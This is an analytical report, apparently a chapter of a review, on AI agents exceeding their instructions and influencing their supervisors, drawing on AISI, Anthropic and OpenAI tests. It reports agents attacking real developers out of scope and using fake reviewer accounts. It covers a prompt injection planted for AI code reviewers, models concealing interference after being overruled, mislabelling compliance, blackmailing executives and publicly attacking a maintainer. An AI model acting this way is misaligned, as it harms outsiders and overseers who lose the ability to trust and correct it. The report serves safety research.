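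Strict filters seem to deter some people. Researchers at the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities by collecting its answers, then gave up and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. This suggests that Fable's protections worked, but also that one provider's restrictions move some demand elsewhere. Bans have a similar limit. The operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude was back within days of losing his accounts. He also changed the platform so that more permissive models handled the biology requests Claude would refuse.

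Vetting can also exclude legitimate users. A large security firm can document its business and clients, but a student or a volunteer who maintains free software may have little to show. These people also find and fix flaws, and without approval they would have to do so with weaker tools than the approved firms have.

Professional credentials don't prove good intentions. Anthropic's report describes a group that attacked about fifty organisations. Two of the group's members were computing students at a Chinese university, and one of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. He might well have passed a check of his professional background. A provider can reduce this risk by continuing to monitor approved users, but that requires keeping records of their work, which security firms may not want to share because the records expose their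 clients' weaknesses.

Approved organisations also become attractive targets. Anthropic found groups trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. He tried more than a dozen routes and failed. An employee of an approved firm could misuse its agent without breaking in, by running it against a company that had never hired the firm. To the provider, this would look like the kind of work the firm was approved to do.

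## When do models exceed their instructions unprompted?

In July 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI testing institute, had AI agents try to break into a simulated computer network. One of them went on to attack a real software developer who had nothing to do with the test, though nobody had asked it to. It kept up the attack through a long series of steps, all apparently meant to finish the job AISI had given it. This differs from fraud, where the person misusing the agent intends the harm, and from the case in which an agent wiped PocketOS's database with a single mistaken request.

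### AISI's test in July 2026

AISI measures models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that resemble a real organisation's. The agent plays "capture the flag", in which it has to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI compared a new range with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to see the models' full capability.

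AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run out of 35. AISI catalogued none in the 44 runs of the remaining five models. That is too few runs to conclude that these models stay in scope, because even if they overstepped in 6% of runs, there would be about a 1 in 15 chance of seeing no out-of-scope actions in 44 runs.

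A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one line of activity. After its first attempts on the range failed, it turned to GitHub, where programmers share code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, coincidental matches in keywords and network records led it to two real developers. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, putting malicious code into software that other people will install. The agent offered an open-source project malware disguised as a bug fix. It created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the change, and emailed the developers to press them to accept it. It also planted a prompt injection for any AI coding assistant that might review the code.

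Another GitHub user publicly flagged the change as malicious. The agent denied wrongdoing and kept trying, but the project's human maintainer, who decides what goes into the code, rejected the change. AISI has found no real-world harm, but says several cases came close to causing it, because the agent was stopped by people's vigilance and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped it.

Agents in separate runs also began to use each other's work. One Mythos 5 agent left its GitHub login in public, with instructions for others attempting the same challenge, and later agents found and reused what it had left. OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol also used a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public, and that it opened accounts with outside services. Sol's other out-of-scope action was to make a server on its test machine, containing attack code meant for the range, reachable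 from the internet. The server didn't work as intended, and the task required neither action.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and the institute shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. By then some of the activity had been going on for up to three days.

### Causes, caveats and the developers' replies

AISI thinks the agents were trying to solve the challenge, and that its own choices made them more likely to do so in this way. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the scope of the task. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave strangers on the internet alone or not to deceive people. It had assumed that models with alignment training didn't need such instructions.

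OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they could not. The two developers were on neither list. The missing rule helps explain the behaviour, but it was still unreasonable, because a human tester hired to break into one company would normally assume that all others were off limits.

The faulty prompts can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents overstepped despite having the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. AISI stresses that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. It also could not establish what the agent believed was real. At one point the agent wrote in its reasoning, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real," but it still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

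Anthropic pointed out the same day that the models had been working on an assignment with their normal safeguards removed, as quoted in Shivam's *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*. OpenAI said that the test configuration did not reflect ordinary deployment. The missing safeguards explain why nothing blocked the attack, but not why the agent chose it. Anthropic seems to have accepted this by October. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes the company as saying that the underlying failures are not necessarily specific to cyber incidents, although the company also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

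### Simulated attacks

To find out how common the behaviour was, AISI's researchers built a simulation in which the agent could not reach any real systems. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) give an agent a hacking challenge with a stated target, usually along with a summary of earlier failed attempts. A second AI model simulates the outside world by inventing the result of every tool call. The researchers record whether the agent attacks anyone other than the target.

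A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The cyber classifiers were off, and Souly and colleagues think these would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

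AISI then rewrote the instructions so that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An invoice agent could similarly treat a finance manager's out-of-office message as approval.

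Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 100 scenarios of this kind for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, which AISI published in October. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the target. They also read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, to see why some models had not tried.

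| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
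| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The rates for Astra and Sol are a little higher than in September, when the researchers excluded some scenarios and measured the rates on the other 90. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because its reasoning was so long that most of its runs reached the limit on input text before finishing.

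The last column makes some of the low rates less reassuring. A model that gives up because it cannot open an email account might attack more often if accounts were easier to get, and so might a more capable successor. This may partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to Sol to Astra.

Capability has continued to grow. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that, in tests published in December, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra both took control of a well-defended simulated network in every completed run. Sol failed every time. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with the newer model. AISI had again disabled the safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. The test measured how well the models attack a target they have permission to attack, not how often they choose a different one. However,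 the results suggest that fewer models will stop because an attack is too difficult.

### Why OpenAI's tests gave the opposite result

AISI found Astra more than four times as likely as Sol to complete a supply-chain attack. In its safety overview for Astra, however, OpenAI states that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall in its alignment evaluations.

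Both findings could be correct. OpenAI's claim covers many kinds of restriction, while AISI tested one kind of attack, mostly in runs that began after a string of failures. Completing such an attack also takes skill, so a more capable model will finish more of the attacks it starts.

On 9 September, OpenAI amended Astra's system card to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training, and how one test, a "honeypot" that tempts the model to misbehave, related to the training. The card now warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. This matters because a model may do better on tests that resemble its training than on others.

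AISI's figures come from more than one round of testing. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* was already reporting scope violations from independent tests when OpenAI released Astra. Souly and colleagues made their simulations more realistic after earlier testing, so rates from different rounds come from somewhat different tests and shouldn't be averaged.

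A larger difficulty is that Astra usually recognised the simulation. In 89% of the October runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in fewer than 10%. An agent that knowingly attacks an imaginary developer has still broken the written rules of its task, as Järviniemi and colleagues point out, but the attack is much weaker evidence of what it would do to a real one. The 29.2% figure is therefore better evidence that Astra disregards scope than that it would attack real people at a similar rate.

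### Have newer models improved?

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. Anthropic credits its training, and found that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test.

AISI is less sure, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might not behave well in real use.

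Anthropic's own replication, published in September, gives some support to AISI's doubts. Its tests were based on recent incidents and included a challenge that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs of that challenge. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%, compared with 1% or less in AISI's scenarios. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. But because the same model's rate can differ this much between two tests of the same tendency, neither rate is much use for predicting its behaviour in a third setting.

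### Outside the simulations

In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed public files, which anyone may read, but went beyond that authorised access by also accessing non-public ones. The case shows that an agent can overstep its authority in a real government system. However, Help Net Security lists it with incidents from AI testing, so it is weak evidence about agents doing office work.

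OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the decision was made because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to a concern that current safeguards may not be enough for future models. Shelving a flagship model is expensive, so OpenAI presumably took the test results seriously, though they don't show how the model would have behaved with customers.

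The best evidence that severe cases are rare comes from Anthropic. After finding a fourth incident that its July review had missed, it searched about 481 million transcripts, including safety tests, training exercises and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. The first scan would probably have missed an agent that overstepped without using the internet, for example by opening a payroll database on the company's own network.

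Milder forms of the same behaviour appear in business settings. Anthropic mentions a simulated business in which Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices, a practice it had earlier called unethical.

### Persistence at a hard task

If agents overstep because they won't give up, we would expect them to do so mostly when the permitted routes fail, and only in ways that serve the task. The July incident fits this well. The agent turned to GitHub after failing on the range, and some agents had a prompt that made the task look impossible. Even the fake reviewer was meant to get the code accepted.

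Difficulty alone cannot explain why models exceed their instructions, because models facing the same obstacle act differently. Anthropic replayed the July run with four models from a point before the attack on GitHub. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, and the three other models did so in 0–13%, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

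The models might have been less restrained if they had taken over partway through the run. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed it from the point where the agent was about to submit the malicious code. Of the seven models in their main analysis, only Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different set-ups, but it suggests that a model may continue an attack it would not have started.

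Anthropic found a similar "momentum effect" in one of the three incidents it disclosed in July. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software, and 15 outside machines had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies checking new packages. Researchers later replayed the run and inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The agent stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when one further step came after the reminder, and 40% when three did.

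A clear prohibition therefore helps, but its effect fades quickly. This could matter a lot in ordinary work, because a deployer usually states the limits once, at the start, and an agent may then take hundreds of steps.

### The belief that nothing is real

An agent might also attack a stranger because it thinks he is a character in the exercise. If so, we would expect it to stop once it has good evidence that he is real, and we would not expect an attack from agents that already know their targets are real.

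One case that fits is another of Irregular's misconfigured tests, in which the prompt wrongly told an OpenAI model that it had no internet access. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real site. The model had been misinformed twice, and a human tester might have made the same mistake. Another is the Anthropic research model that stopped when it realised its target was real, although it carried on in most of Anthropic's replays.

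Mythos 5 fits much less well. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 statements to the agent's context-compaction summary, saying in various ways that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet. With about four statements added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

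Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many human programmers keep such a file. It also argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so this route must be part of it, and it sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported carrying on, and call this "motivated reasoning".

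Anthropic found the same pattern in the PyPI incident. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated new evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from that run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the results to have come from real systems, so the model could evidently read the evidence correctly when nothing depended on its answer.

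In September, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation that Claude had believed its targets were simulated, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model had said. The explanation never fitted Claude Opus 4.7, which knew its target was a real company but assumed it was in scope.

Still, what the model reads about its situation makes some difference. When a tool result in the PyPI replays explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that 16 such statements had no effect. The results may differ because Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result, whereas AISI put its statements in a summary of earlier work. AISI's agent was also further into its attack.

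The summaries can also reinforce a mistaken belief. In the July run, the host's summary described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim", so the agent later read its own guess as part of the record.

### Aims that conflict with the deployer's

The most worrying explanation is that the model is pursuing a goal its deployer does not share. We would expect such a model to sometimes exceed its instructions when the task gives it no reason to, continue acting after finishing the task, or hide its actions from the people who run it.

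Some features of the July incident look like this. The agent deceived people without being instructed to, and agents in separate runs shared accounts. But it directed the deception at the maintainer, who stood between it and the flag, and the agents used the shared accounts to solve the same challenge. Järviniemi and colleagues think the bias in Mythos 5's reasoning probably came from a drive to complete its task, though they say this is hard to analyse. In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no coordination, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

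Anthropic's researchers paused the PyPI run to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might do real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the researchers described the answer as a private note that no operator would read. Anthropic does not consider the effect large, but the difference suggests that the model was adjusting what it told its supervisors, which simple persistence would not explain.

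Training could lead a model to exceed its instructions without giving it any aim of its own. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and AISI's researchers suspect that this favours models that reach whichever conclusion lets them continue the task. They had no access to the training runs, so their evidence is indirect. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its own training runs, but the rate did not rise as training went on, and it has not identified a root cause.

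Persistence and conflicting aims also overlap. AISI wanted the agent to get the flag and leave strangers alone, but had not thought to write down the second aim. The agent pursued the first at the expense of the second. The invoice agent that splits a payment to get under the approval limit also puts its task ahead of something its operator wants, and it can cause a loss without any secret plan. Evidence of a separate aim would have to come from a different kind of case, such as an agent that had paid the invoices and then used the bank account for something nobody had asked for.

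## How can an agent influence the people who supervise it?

When the invoice agent split a €14,000 payment, it avoided asking the finance manager for approval. Even if it had asked, the manager would have relied largely on what the agent told him, so he could still have approved a bad payment.

Suppose a manager who supervises an agent should reject an invoice because it charges for more than the €4,000 of goods the company ordered. If the agent misreads the order and reports that the amounts match, the manager approves the payment because of an error. If the agent notices the mismatch but reports a match anyway, it deceives him. It flatters him if he has already called the supplier reliable and it agrees just to please him. An agent that argues for prompt payment until he gives in has persuaded him, even if everything it told him was true. It coerces him if it threatens to reveal something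 embarrassing unless he approves the payment.

A manager who reads a false statement from an agent may be unable to tell from the statement alone whether it is an error or a deception. An investigator can sometimes tell by reading the agent's reasoning and the results its tools returned.

Errors by agents have misled people at real companies, but most of the evidence of deception and coercion comes from tests. Flattery occurs in released chat products. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. There is much less evidence on how often flattery leads a supervisor to approve an action the agent should not take.

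### What the supervisor sees

A finance manager who is asked to approve a payment could open the invoice, the order and the supplier's bank details himself. But if the agent's request includes the summary "Supplier verified, amount matches order, due Friday", he will probably read only that before approving. The same model did the work and wrote the summary, so a mistake in the work is likely to reappear in the summary.

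Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that a fluent explanation can take the place of evidence. A model may write its explanation after the fact, and the explanation may not reflect what produced the action. People often say when they are unsure, or hedge in ways their colleagues have learned to recognise, but a model tends to sound equally confident whether or not it has good grounds. A company can also question or discipline an employee who vouched for a bad payment, but when an agent vouches for one, nobody is responsible unless the company has decided who is. The paper is conceptual and includes no measurements, so it helps explain why reviews might fail but not how often they do.

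Approval fatigue and automation bias weaken review further. Approval fatigue sets in when people face so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Automation bias, which researchers studied in pilots and doctors long before there were AI agents, is the tendency to accept an automated system's reports without looking for evidence against them. Sending fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but it may do little about automation bias, which can get worse as the agent becomes more reliable.

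Some of this trust is reasonable. Suppose one in 500 payment requests is wrong, a wrong payment costs the company €1,000, and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking all 500 would take almost 42 hours. If the manager's time costs €30 an hour, the company would spend about €1,250 to prevent a loss of €1,000, so approving everything would be cheaper. But if the one wrong payment is for €14,000, approving everything would cost far more than checking, and the manager may not be able to tell which request is wrong without checking it.

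### How often users approve

The best data on approvals come from Claude Code, which by default asks before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests.

That figure doesn't show that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. If one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9%. A better measure is the share of dangerous requests that people stop. In the Anthropic experiment that @IT reported, fewer than one in seven testers stopped a plainly dangerous command, and testers did worse later in a session. If @IT's figures are right, approval fatigue could explain the decline, but not why most testers missed the command even early on.

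People who use such agents for work face many requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. At one request every two minutes, they would make 600 decisions a week.

Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

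Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, watching the agent and stepping in when necessary instead of approving every step. The Decoder was more sceptical, noting that these users grant the agent much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The higher interruption rate is also less reassuring because few interruptions seem to have been meant to prevent harm. When Claude classified the reasons people gave for interrupting, the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some people interrupted because they already had enough help.

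Watching an agent also works only if the user can react before the damage is done. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

The figures don't show that experience itself makes people more trusting, because users who reach 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with agents from the start, and some may have taken a while to change the default setting. Better performance also justifies some of the trust. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

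Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls that other companies' agents made through its API. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for highly complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Claude made these classifications from limited context, and they don't show whether the person looked closely. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

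### Harm through advice alone at Meta

In March 2026 an AI agent contributed to a security incident at Meta without changing any system itself. The Information first reported the incident after seeing internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked the in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

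The answer contained a mistake, and an employee who followed it gave other engineers access to large amounts of company and user data that they had no permission to see. Futurism reports that the exposure lasted almost two hours, while ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says it lasted over two. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. The company said that nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta found no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

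A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee knew from a disclaimer that the answer came from a bot. The spokesperson said the incident would not have happened "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks".

Meta is right that a person made the change that exposed the data. But the agent also acted, by posting to the forum without approval from the engineer running it. If it had waited for approval, that engineer might have noticed the mistake. The disclaimer evidently didn't prompt the employee to check the answer.

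Nik Kairinos, chief executive of the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access to cause a breach, only a person who trusted its output. He sells products for this kind of problem, but his point seems correct. Tighter limits on what the agent could do to Meta's data would not have helped, because the breach happened through the employee's permissions. One of Amazon's outages that month had a similar cause: an engineer followed wrong advice from an AI tool. In both cases the advice was mistaken, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that either system was trying to mislead anyone.

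### Can AI out-argue people?

An agent that is wrong may be more dangerous if it can also argue well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The preprint first appeared in June, and several of its authors work at AISI.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI model that argued for the position, without being told which it was. Afterwards they rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change in a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

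The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard. All but the randomly recruited workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics by vote and were paid for about eight hours of research.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
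| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters with AI in the same experiment. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

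AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can provide. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with participants changing their minds as accurate ones, and participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false.

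The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

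In some respects, a finance manager should be harder to persuade than these participants. He knows that he is dealing with an AI agent and can check its claims against the order. He may also have to answer for a bad payment, whereas the participants risked at most a pound. The researchers instructed their models to persuade, which nobody would normally tell an invoice agent to do. The study is therefore good evidence of what models can do when asked to change someone's mind, but it does not show how often a workplace agent would try.

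Other features of the study apply better to agents and their supervisors. Agents usually communicate with supervisors in text, and can send a long justification faster than anyone could check it. The effect fades over time, but this protects a manager less than a voter, since the money may leave the account minutes after he approves the payment. He may also deal with the same agent every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

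### Deception by agents in tests

An agent can give a false report without deceiving anyone in the sense used here. After losing 116 GB of a Windows user's files, Claude Code told him that nothing was damaged. It had checked only that the folders still existed. To show deception, researchers need evidence that the model had the correct information and concealed it.

In one simulation from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), an agent at a fictional AI lab had objected to an experiment, and the project lead had overruled it. In that role, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this from the team in 11 of them. In one run, it reported that the experiment had succeeded and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions.

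Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, concealed its interference in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never concealed interference in 200 runs, though each sometimes interfered and told the team. Open interference still goes against the lead's decision, but she can correct it.

The researchers were looking for failures and had refined this scenario partly against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates are a poor guide to how often models deceive people in ordinary work. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini said that it might be in a test. It concealed its interference about as often in the other eight, but with so few runs this is weak evidence about whether suspecting a test made a difference.

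A second experiment is relevant to companies that use one model to check another and report the result to a person. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which another AI had refused its operator's instruction for ethical reasons, and asked whether that AI had complied. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that future models would learn to avoid behaviour labelled "non-compliant", Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. The rate was 16.7% when it was told that future models would learn to avoid behaviour labelled "compliant", and 27.8% when the prompt mentioned no consequence.

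In some cases the model acknowledged the refusal in its reasoning before giving the false label, which makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely. Under a stricter definition of non-compliance, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell to 6.7%, but the model then usually gave no valid label, mostly because it declined to choose. Models from other companies rarely gave the wrong label in the original test. The researchers caution against ranking companies on these results because they chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

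The agent that invented a reviewer during AISI's July test deceived real people rather than simulated ones, but it was trying to solve a test challenge. Anthropic lists models pursuing their own goals among the threats its approval system should guard against, but says it does not currently see this in practice. Its internal incidents involved agents that were too eager to finish a task. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives, but an overeager agent could also give its supervisor a misleading report.

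### The blackmail experiment

The best-known evidence of coercion is an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes how researchers gave a model a harmless business goal and control of an email account at a fictional company. The model read company emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair, which the model could use to threaten him.

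An agent can blackmail the people who supervise it. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for leading companies' models when they faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict with their goal. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 96%. The models needed only the access to read and send email that their job already required.

Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. The researchers had presented the model with a secret, an imminent threat and a means of blackmail, a combination that few office agents will encounter. The 96% rate in this test therefore doesn't mean that a deployed agent would blackmail people nearly as often.

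The experiment could still expose a weakness in how developers had trained the models. Anthropic looked for the cause and reported in *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) that almost all of Claude 4's alignment training had used ordinary chat conversations without tools, and that the good behaviour it taught did not carry over reliably to agents. That gap would have affected Claude 4 in less contrived situations too, even if blackmail never came up.

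Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has never resorted to blackmail in this test. Developers can get that result by training a model on very similar scenarios, but such training might do little to improve its behaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after such training, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike those it was trained on.

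Anthropic found that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour worked better than training it on examples alone. Averaged across three tests, including one for blackmail, training an experimental model on examples of good conduct reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. These examples did not resemble the tests, so their success is better evidence that the improvement will carry over to new situations.

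The original blackmail rates are therefore out of date for Claude, but Anthropic's result covers only its own models. The company also concedes that its methods cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action by itself.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun put pressure on a real person outside a test. It ran on OpenClaw, the software that had deleted Summer Yue's emails. The agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, and a maintainer rejected the change. The agent then published a personal attack on him, which Lynch and colleagues describe as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

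The maintainer did not supervise the agent, but he had the authority to accept or reject its work, much as a finance manager can approve or reject payments. The agent could attack him without breaking into anything because its owner had given it a place to publish.

The owner later came forward anonymously. He said he had not told the agent to write the attack or read it before it appeared, but he had given the agent standing instructions that encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not back down. Outsiders can't fully verify his account. If it is accurate, the agent chose the target and the method itself, but the owner had made a confrontation more likely and let the agent publish without review.

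The agent's public attack on the maintainer's reputation is the closest known case to coercion by an agent in ordinary use. In the blackmail experiment, by contrast, the models threatened to reveal a secret unless the executive gave in. The maintainer's case shows that an agent can try to punish someone for saying no, which could make a reviewer more reluctant to reject its work next time, but one case can't show how common such behaviour is.

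## What economic influence can an agent gain through ordinary transactions?

An AI agent that never misleads its supervisor can still affect other people through what it buys and sells and the prices it charges. Most of these transactions are small and fully authorised. An agent gains influence mainly by making many of them, or because other agents make similar ones.

### How an agent gets money to spend

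An agent given a card number or a bank key can spend whatever the account allows. Two protocols released in September 2025 allow narrower permissions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses "mandates", digitally signed records of what the user has agreed to. A user who is present signs for a particular basket at a particular price, while one who wants the agent to buy something later signs the conditions in advance, for example two concert tickets for at most €150 in total, before Friday. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, uses a token that works only for one merchant and up to a set amount.

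A cap like this limits what the user can lose, but within it the agent still decides who gets the money. If 10,000 people each let an agent built on the same model spend €150, the model's preferences among sellers determine where up to €1.5 million goes.

Agents can also work for sellers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) mentions designs for merchant agents that connect to a shop's catalogue, stock and pricing systems and prepare price changes for a person to approve. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, China's largest second-hand platform. Many pricing programs let a firm set a minimum and a maximum price, which is the closest equivalent to a spending cap.

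### Which seller the agent picks

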